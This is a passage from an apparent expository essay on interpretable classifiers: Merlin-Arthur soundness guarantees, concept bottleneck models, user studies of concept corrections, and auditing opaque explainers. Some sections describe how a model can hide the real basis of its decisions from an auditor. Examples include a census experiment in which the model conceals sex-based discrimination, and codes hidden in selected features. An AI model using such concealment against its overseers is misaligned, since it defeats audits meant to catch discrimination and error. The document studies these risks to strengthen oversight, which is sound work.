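Let c(x) be the correct label of input x, either +1 or −1, and let 0 stand for "don't know". M(x) is Merlin's selection, M̂(x) is Morgana's, and A is Arthur's answer. The model's performance depends on two error rates, ε_c and ε_s. For each of the two labels,

Completeness: P(A(M(x)) = c(x)) ≥ 1 − ε_c

Soundness: P(A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)) ≤ ε_s

Completeness means that Arthur is usually right when it gets Merlin's selections. Soundness means that Morgana's selections rarely lead Arthur to return the wrong label. People can estimate both from test data without understanding how Arthur, Merlin or Morgana works. They need both, because an Arthur that always returned "don't know" would be perfectly sound but never right.

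Wäldchen and colleagues use precision to measure how good Merlin's selections are as evidence. The precision of a selected feature is the probability that a random input containing it has the same label as the original input. The calculation doesn't take into account that Merlin chose the feature, so Merlin and Arthur can't raise precision by using features as a code. A patch of sky that is equally common in both kinds of picture has a precision of 50%, however well they use it to signal the label.

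Their min-max theorem starts from the lowest error rate that any Arthur could achieve with a given Merlin against the best possible Morgana:

ε_M = min_A max_M̂ P(A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x))

The theorem states that there is a set of inputs, with total probability at least 1 − ε_M, on which Merlin's selections have a precision of 100%. The proof starts by removing every input on which the best Arthur fails. If a feature Merlin selected from a remaining boat picture also appeared in a remaining island picture, Morgana could have used it to make Arthur misclassify the island picture, because Arthur takes the feature as evidence of a boat. The island picture would therefore already have been removed, which contradicts the assumption that it remained.

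Precision also sets a minimum for the average information I that the selected features give about the label:

I ≥ H(c) − H_b(p), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the average precision and H(c) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the selection. If the two labels are equally common, H(c) is 1 bit. At a precision of 95%, H_b is about 0.29, so the features contain at least 0.71 bits. At 80%, the minimum is 0.28 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

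### Fish, fruit and the limits of the theorem

The theorem guarantees perfect precision only after some inputs are removed, and an unusual set of 14 pictures shows why that matters. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish.

Merlin shows Arthur a fish if the picture is in the first class and a fruit if it is in the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so the error is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, in its own picture and in the crowded one, so knowing that a picture contains a particular fish gives no information about its class. With more kinds of fish and fruit, the error could be arbitrarily small, and each feature on its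 own would still give no information about the class.

The trick works because the fish are spread over many pictures in one class and concentrated in one picture in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it by a number κ. Among the pictures with fish, each fish appears in one-sixth of those in the first class and all of those in the second, so κ is 6. They then prove a bound for the full set of inputs:

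p ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the ratio between the more common label and the rarer one. α compares how often Morgana and Merlin find a convincing feature where one exists. Suppose that both error rates are 2.5%, the labels are equally common, and Morgana is as good at searching as Merlin, so that B and α are both 1. The guarantee then depends on κ:

| κ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
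|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 6 | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| 19 | 65% | 0.06 bits |
| 40 | below 50% | none |

Nobody can currently measure κ for a realistic dataset, but it can't exceed the number of features Merlin could choose from in one input. If every review had 24 words and Merlin always passed on six consecutive words, that limit would be 19, and even these low error rates would guarantee almost nothing. The limit would be 2,024 if Merlin could pick any three words.

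The real κ may be far lower, and a model may be unable to exploit a high κ. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, proved that finding the least informative selections that still pass both tests is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Wäldchen points out, the result concerns the worst case, and training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case but works well in practice.

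The value of α is a more practical concern because it depends on who runs the test. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a hypothetical class of images with only a few bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each image has a counterpart in the other class with the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can pass on the few bright pixels, and Arthur can check their sum. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find pixels with the right sum in the crowded image, which can take far too long. The model would then seem perfectly sound only because Morgana's search was too weak.

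### Hiding a person's sex from the auditor

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the method prevents deliberate concealment. They trained a model on census records of about 29,000 people to accept men and reject women. Merlin could pass on only one fact about each person, and training penalized Merlin for choosing the person's sex.

Without Morgana, Merlin sent Arthur the person's education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of fact revealed the sex. When the researchers added Morgana and required at least 90% soundness, the model could no longer both discriminate and hide that it was doing so. With the same penalty, Merlin went back to sending the person's sex. With a heavier penalty, Merlin kept the sex hidden, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about what it would get by guessing.

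The researchers had first removed marital status and family relationship from the records. When they put these back, the model discriminated with 71% accuracy despite the heavy penalty, mostly by passing on the family relationship. The theory allows this, since a word like "husband" reveals a person's sex, but an auditor can at least read the word and object.

Their other experiment used images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time. The images were simple enough that the same pixels often recurred, so the researchers could measure precision directly. For example, one selection from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. Assuming κ and α were not extreme, the measured precision was always above the calculated minimum, but for small selections that minimum was much too low to be useful. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are small, and the results don't show whether κ stays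 low for long texts or medical images.

### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers work badly on larger collections of photographs, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the method to named concepts. For photographs, a vision-language model scores how well each of 10,000 words and phrases fits the picture. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores, and Arthur answers from them.

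| Photographs | Ordinary network, accuracy | Pixels, completeness and soundness | Concepts, completeness and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 81.5% | 15.3%, 96.3% | 83.3%, 99.99% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 35.1%, 99.7% | 67.0%, 99.9% |
| Scenes with logical class rules | 65.8% | 42.6%, 97.7% | 75.4%, 97.9% |

This is a large improvement over pixels, and the model was more accurate than an ordinary network on two of the three collections. On ImageNet, it scored slightly below the 68.6% achieved by a simple concept model with no Morgana.

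However, nothing in the game checks the concept scores themselves. The vision-language model stays fixed, and both selectors can only choose from the scores it supplies. If it wrongly detects a handle on a cup, Merlin can pass on the error, and Morgana cannot challenge it. The opacity has moved again, from the selector to the concept extractor. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the extractor's quality and inherits its biases, and that their guarantee holds only relative to the concepts the extractor supplies.

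The guarantee is also hard to apply to such scores. Precision depends on how often a feature recurs with the same label, but an exact set of 32 decimal numbers will hardly ever occur in two photographs. The set therefore identifies the label trivially, as a serial number would, whether or not the concepts are relevant. Turan and colleagues don't calculate the bound, and describe the theory as a motivation for their method. Their soundness figures are useful, but they measure resistance only to the particular Morgana they trained.

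Morgana can't expose a misleading pattern that runs through all the data either. In one test with computer-generated scenes, gray cubes revealed the class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. The model trained with Morgana scored 94.2% on the test pictures, slightly below the 95.0% of a similar concept model trained without it. After the researchers added 105 pictures without the misleading pattern to the training data, the model with Morgana scored 97.1% and the one without it scored 94.8%.

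### Choosing between equally informative explanations

Mixed evidence makes high soundness hard to achieve. In the film review, Merlin could show Arthur "I would happily see it again", and Morgana could show it "The plot makes no sense". If Arthur accepts both as evidence, Morgana will fool it. If it returns "don't know" for either phrase, it will fail to label some reviews that offer no better evidence. A model with short explanations can therefore score well on both tests only if such conflicts are rare or if it can find features that settle them. Conflicting evidence is common in loan and parole decisions.

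Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from hiring software. An auditor would treat the model's past decisions as the correct labels and test Arthur with an independent Morgana. If Arthur passed, they argue, the selected features would be "verifiably the basis of the hiring decisions". This claim goes further than their theorems, which prove only that the features are informative about the decisions. Wäldchen's earlier paper makes the same claim but adds that the selected features don't explain the model's whole reasoning. Both papers warn that the features may be correlated with the label without causing it.

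Suppose a company's model rejects 95% of applicants without a degree and 95% of those with less than three years of experience. For an applicant in both groups, the two facts are equally informative, and the guarantee allows Merlin to give either one. If Merlin gives "no degree", the applicant might spend years earning one, reapply with no more experience, and be rejected again.

The guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't identify the exceptions. The 5% of applicants without a degree whom the model accepts might all come from the same wealthy neighborhood. Merlin would pass on something favorable for them, such as "led a team of twelve", and "no degree" for everyone else. "No degree" would still have a precision of 95%, and the neighborhood would never appear in an explanation.

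## What an overseer can still do when the explainer is opaque

A concept model has graded a knee x-ray as severe arthritis. One of its ten ratings indicates a large bone spur, but the radiologist reviewing the case recognizes the "spur" as a flaw in the image. When the radiologist corrects that rating, the predictor returns a milder grade. The correction gives this patient a better answer, but nobody knows why the extractor mistook the flaw for a spur or which other patients' x-rays it will misread.

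How much the explainer's opacity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss three uses: disputing a decision, debugging the model and taking advice from it. Two other uses are correcting the explanation to change the answer and predicting what the model will do with new inputs.

| Use | What the radiologist can do | What the radiologist can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the grade | Point to the false bone spur | Challenge whatever led the extractor to report it |
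| Correct the grade | Change the rating and get a new grade | Prevent the same mistake on the next x-ray |
| Take advice | Compare the ten ratings with the image | Tell whether a plausible rating rests on the right evidence |
| Debug the model | Trace the mistake to the extractor | Find its cause inside the extractor |
| Foresee behavior | Work out the grade for any set of ratings | Tell which x-rays will get wrong ratings |

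### Disputing a decision

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can dispute a selector model's decision by objecting that it wrongly ignored some words or that the words it selected don't support the answer. With a concept model, they can also object that a value is false. Each objection concerns something specific that other people can check, which a bare grade of "severe" doesn't offer.

There is some evidence that seeing a model's concepts helps people reject its wrong answers. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. A concept model classified eight of the ten correctly, using six concepts such as time pressure and a request to open an attachment. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with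 68% for people who also saw its concepts. The difference was barely statistically significant, and over all ten emails the two groups did about equally well (81% and 83%).

An opaque explainer makes the first kind of objection hard to settle. If a filmmaker complains that a model ignored the praise in a review, the selector may have weighed the praise before leaving it out of the rationale. Neither the filmmaker nor the company that runs the model can tell from the rationale whether it did.

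Some faults never lead to a dispute. *ReCAP* (2026), a paper on medical concept models, points out that a model can reach the right diagnosis through concepts it predicted wrongly. A patient with a correct diagnosis has no reason to object, so the false concept stays in the record unless someone checks it.

### Correcting the explanation

The best results for correction come from simulations. Koh and colleagues replaced their model's predicted ratings with the true ones from the dataset, in a fixed order they had worked out on separate x-rays. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, two corrections reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of the true ratings came from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they add that only a study with people could establish this.

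*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* reports a similar gain for skin lesions, again with a simulated clinician who corrected every concept. Real corrections may be less reliable. Koh and colleagues also simulated corrections for bird photographs, and they call those results optimistic because the simulation assumed that experts never misidentify concepts.

Written explanations can be corrected in the same way. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier labels a picture from a caption alone. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, the researchers added one typical concept of the right class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. But they had to know the right class to choose the concept, so the experiment shows that the classifier responds to edits without showing that a user could have found the right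 one.

None of these experiments shows how the explainer arrived at a false value. A correction overwrites the explainer's output, so a good result shows only that the predictor handles true values sensibly. In an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga, for example, a network was never trained to predict concepts, but during training, 22 of its internal numbers were sometimes replaced with the true values of bird concepts. Afterward, entering true values improved its answers, as it would in a proper concept model. Yet the numbers the network itself produced predicted the concepts less accurately than an independently trained extractor did, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.94.

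### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that gave very little weight to the concepts. Entering the true ratings slightly increased its error, because its predictor had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts they were named after. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore tests models with false values as well as true ones. If a predictor depends on the concepts, true values should improve its answers and false values should make them worse. A model that gets its information some other way should be less affected by either.

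A correction can also do harm when a person fixes some concepts but not others. Suppose a transparent predictor adds the rating for bone spurs to the rating for joint narrowing. The true ratings are 1 and 2, but the extractor reports 2 and 1. The total of 3 is still right because the two mistakes cancel out. If the radiologist notices only the overstated spur rating and correctly changes it to 1, the total falls to 2, which is wrong.

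Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this problem. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

Here R_S is the model's average error after someone has corrected the concepts in S, and R_∅ is its average error before any correction. A positive value means that the corrections increase the average error. In practice, corrections are nearly always partial, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

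They also prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage and still perform much worse after a true correction. For example, the unnamed numbers might indicate when the extractor has mistaken an image flaw for a spur, and the predictor might have learned to ignore the spur in those cases. After the radiologist removes the spur, the predictor receives "no spur" together with the sign of a false spur. That combination never appeared in training, so the predictor's answer could be anything.

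To remedy this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained the model to answer well when all concepts have their true values. Verghese and colleagues found that this reduces the harm from complete corrections but does not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They added a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction increases the error. Together, the two made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy. Builders can therefore fix much of this problem by training for it, even if they don't understand the extractor.

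### What happens when people make the corrections

In a second study, Bogani and colleagues asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs. The model was again right about eight of the ten pictures. The researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all six concepts, such as a striped chest.

| Help from the model | Emails, people's accuracy | Birds, people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
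| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing to the group averages. One reason is that in each study, about a third of the people who had this option never used it. In the bird study, those who used it were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the model's answer. They may have been more motivated, though in the email study, leaving out the people who never changed a concept made no difference.

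Most of the changes people made were to wrong values. With the birds, they changed 5% of the right values but only 33% of the wrong ones, even though the features were easy to see in the pictures. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values, and this did not improve their accuracy. Bogani and colleagues conclude that correction helps most when people are unsure of the answer but can easily judge the concepts. In the x-ray case, a radiologist can easily judge the concepts, but a patient perhaps cannot.

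A smaller study with experts is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin lesions each, with help from a model that used 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten. Seven of the doctors made a total of 93 changes to concept values, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not make the diagnoses more accurate. The predictor apparently gave little weight to the concepts the doctors changed.

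### Taking advice

Someone who takes advice from a model doesn't know the right answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that they can trust the model more when its explanation contains the kind of information that should affect the answer, and less when it consists of punctuation. The coupling helps here because the predictor used what the person sees.

The doctors in the study by Furby and colleagues seem to have relied on the model too much when they left its concepts unchanged. In those cases they agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. The researchers infer that making changes helped the doctors judge how far to trust the model, but doctors who already doubted a diagnosis may have been more likely to look for a mistake in the concepts. Doctors who made changes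 were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, so any better judgment did not lead to better diagnoses.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one comparison of explanation formats for skin conditions, lay people became more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

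An opaque extractor is probably most dangerous for the people who most need advice. An experienced radiologist can compare the reported bone spur with the image, but a trainee who isn't sure what a spur looks like may find the grade more convincing because it comes with a reason. If the extractor reacted to a flaw in the image, the trainee can't tell that from the explanation.

### Debugging the model

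Jacovi and Goldberg say that a rationale lets developers tell whether a model focused on the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. Concept models allow the same distinction. If the spur rating is false, the error is in the extractor. If all ten ratings are true and the grade is still wrong, the error is in the predictor or the list of concepts. This starting point, which an ordinary network lacks, may be the most dependable thing developers get from the coupling.

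The division lets an overseer locate the fault but not its cause. The extractor may have reacted to the flaw itself, to general wear in the joint or to a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images. The false rating looks the same in all three cases, but each requires different new training images.

Even sorting mistakes into selector errors and predictor errors can mislead. If a dominant selector reacts to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, the selector's mistake looks like the predictor's.

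### Foreseeing what the model will do next

Anyone with access to the predictor can try out an explanation and see what answer it leads to. The radiologist can establish that removing the spur would lower the grade for any patient whose other ratings are the same. But to predict the next patient's grade, the radiologist also has to predict the ratings.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well people can do this with selectors. They trained two selector models to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. One, PG, uses the method of Lei and colleagues and either selects a word or leaves it out. The other, CR, gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, and they counted every word with a weight above 0 as selected. Each model selected about a quarter of the words.

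They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective in each sentence with another word of the same meaning. They used a language model to propose words that would sound natural and a dictionary of synonyms to confirm the meaning. For example, "piece of action moviemaking" became "slice of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. The students also judged that the original rationale would still be adequate for all 91.

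The researchers counted only word replacements that left the model's answer unchanged, yet the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for CR, the more accurate of the two models, and 22.6% for PG. With PG, 78% of the changes in selection were at the replaced word itself, while with CR about 70% were at other words, often five or more positions away. In one sentence, replacing "writer" with "author" changed which words CR selected.

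Most sentences had some replacements that changed the rationale and others that didn't, and the affected words were spread evenly over the sentence. Adjectives and adverbs carry most of the sentiment, so it makes sense that they were more stable than nouns and verbs.

In the last part of the study, graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten real examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. They then answered 20 questions, each asking which of two pairs of rationales the model had actually produced. They got 45 of 80 answers right, or 56%. Some used theories about grammar or unusual words, and others reported "lots of guessing".

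This is weak evidence that people can't learn to predict a selector. Eighty answers to 20 questions means only four participants. People who guessed every time would get 45 or more right about one time in six, but the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 65%. Ten examples is also very little practice. The models were tiny by current standards, with about 7 million parameters each, and trained on a laptop in 15 minutes. They classified fewer than half of the sentences correctly.

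An unstable rationale can still be a good one. A review may contain several phrases that would each justify the label, and a person asked twice might not underline the same one. But if replacing "writer" with "author" changes which words the model selects, a reader can't rely on those words to predict what it will select from the next review.

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested whether people could guess a selector model's label from its rationale. They already had the explanation and had to predict only the predictor's step, which should be easier than predicting the explanation too. When the rationale was 10% of the review, they scored 0.61, slightly below the 0.63 for randomly chosen words. With longer rationales, they did better than with random words, and their accuracy leveled off at about 40% of the text.

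*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up. Persuasive but irrelevant explanations distracted people, and explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they never mentioned. The models in this study were not coupled, but in a coupled model, a selector that left out a control-flow feature would cause this last problem.

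People can predict behavior well when the explanation describes the right thing. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent, a program that takes a series of actions, and predicted its next one. They did significantly better with a generated explanation of its behavior than without one, and about as well as with a human expert's explanation. The method explains an existing agent from the outside, so people don't need a coupling to predict behavior. The selector studies suggest that a coupling alone isn't enough.

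It would help the radiologist most to know in advance which ratings will be false. Koh and colleagues showed that false ratings can become more common when the setting changes. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. Their independently trained model got 7.2% of the concepts wrong in this test, compared with 3.4% on ordinary photographs, and the share of birds it misidentified rose from 24% to 48%. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds in the same test.

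In *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) propose a model that gives its usual explanation only when it is confident about the concepts. Otherwise it bypasses them and answers without an explanation, which warns the overseer. This is less misleading than a made-up explanation, but an extractor can be confident and wrong. Their test also requires only that the most probable concept score above 0.75, which suits their data because each picture has exactly one true concept. In the x-ray case, a confident rating for joint narrowing would be enough to pass the test, even if the model was unsure about the bone spur.

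### What many cases reveal

A single explanation can't show whether the false bone spur was bad luck or part of a pattern. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 x-rays and finds 30 false spurs, 24 of them among the 200 images from an older machine. The error rate is then 12% for that machine and 0.75% for the others. The hospital still doesn't know what the extractor reacts to, but it can have a person check every spur the model reports on images from the older machine. That check gives the hospital much of what it would have gained from understanding the extractor.

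An overseer can detect a hidden code only over many cases, not from a single mask, however strange it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg needed many masks to predict a model's decisions from them. The tests for encoding and leakage also require many cases, as do the error rates of a model trained against a hostile selector. All of these measurements treat the explainer as a black box.

Such audits can find things that even a fully readable predictor leaves open. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test in which a model checks completed Sudoku puzzles. The concepts are the 27 rules that each row, column and block must satisfy, and the predictor accepts a puzzle only if all 27 hold. A single false concept is therefore enough to reject a correct puzzle. If the extractor gets each rule wrong 1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the model will reject

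1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24%

of correct puzzles. If all the mistakes fall on the same few puzzles, perhaps because of bad handwriting, it will reject only 1%. Nobody can tell which figure is right from the predictor and the separate error rates, because the answer depends on how the extractor's mistakes go together. People have to observe this over many puzzles.

Audits need true concept values, and Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labeling m concepts costs m times as much as labeling one. Audit results also apply only to cases like the ones in the sample, so if a hospital buys a new x-ray machine, its old sample may be of little use. Even with the same machine, if the hospital checks 300 x-rays and finds no false spurs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

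### Explaining the explainer

Researchers can also study the extractor itself with after-the-fact methods, such as maps that highlight the pixels behind a rating. These are largely the methods that coupled models were meant to replace, and it is again uncertain whether their explanations are faithful. Zheng and colleagues add that there is no standard method for interpreting a selector.

The evidence from users is mixed. Furby and colleagues gave half of their 12 doctors highlighted maps for the concepts. This group diagnosed 81.7% of the lesions correctly, against 75.0% for the other group, but with so few doctors the difference could be chance. Doctors with the maps agreed more strongly that they needed no help to understand the explanations. They changed concept values only 11 times, compared with 82 in the other group, and the researchers classed none of the 11 as an attempt to correct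 a mistake. They may have made fewer changes because they found answers to their questions in the maps, or because having the maps made them less inclined to check.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, compares three studies of prostate scans. Ten radiologists rated highlighted maps poorly, mainly because the maps pointed to the wrong places, and a companion study found that such methods did not help radiologists detect lesions. A third study gave seven radiologists concepts they could interact with, and reported better understanding, trust and scoring. The studies were all small and differed in design, but if the pattern holds, explaining a concept extractor with maps would use the weaker kind of explanation to support the stronger one.

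The coupling still makes the old methods easier to use, because developers can apply them to one finding at a time. It's hard to say which pixels should matter for "severe arthritis", since the grade combines several findings. But a map for "bone spur" should highlight the edge of the joint, and if it highlights a corner of the image instead, a developer has good reason to investigate. The developer can cover that corner and see whether the rating changes, which doesn't depend on trusting the map. A map that highlights the edge of the joint proves much less, because a flaw in the image can lie there too.

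This helps less with selectors. There is no agreed reason why a selector should have preferred "I would happily see it again" to the complaint about the plot, so a developer has nothing to check an after-the-fact explanation against.

Builders could instead replace the extractor with another coupled model, which might first outline each bone and then rate spurs from the outlines alone. A radiologist could check the outlines too, and might find them easier to judge than spurs. But a network would still have to turn the pixels into outlines, and the radiologist would have one more set of values to check for every patient.
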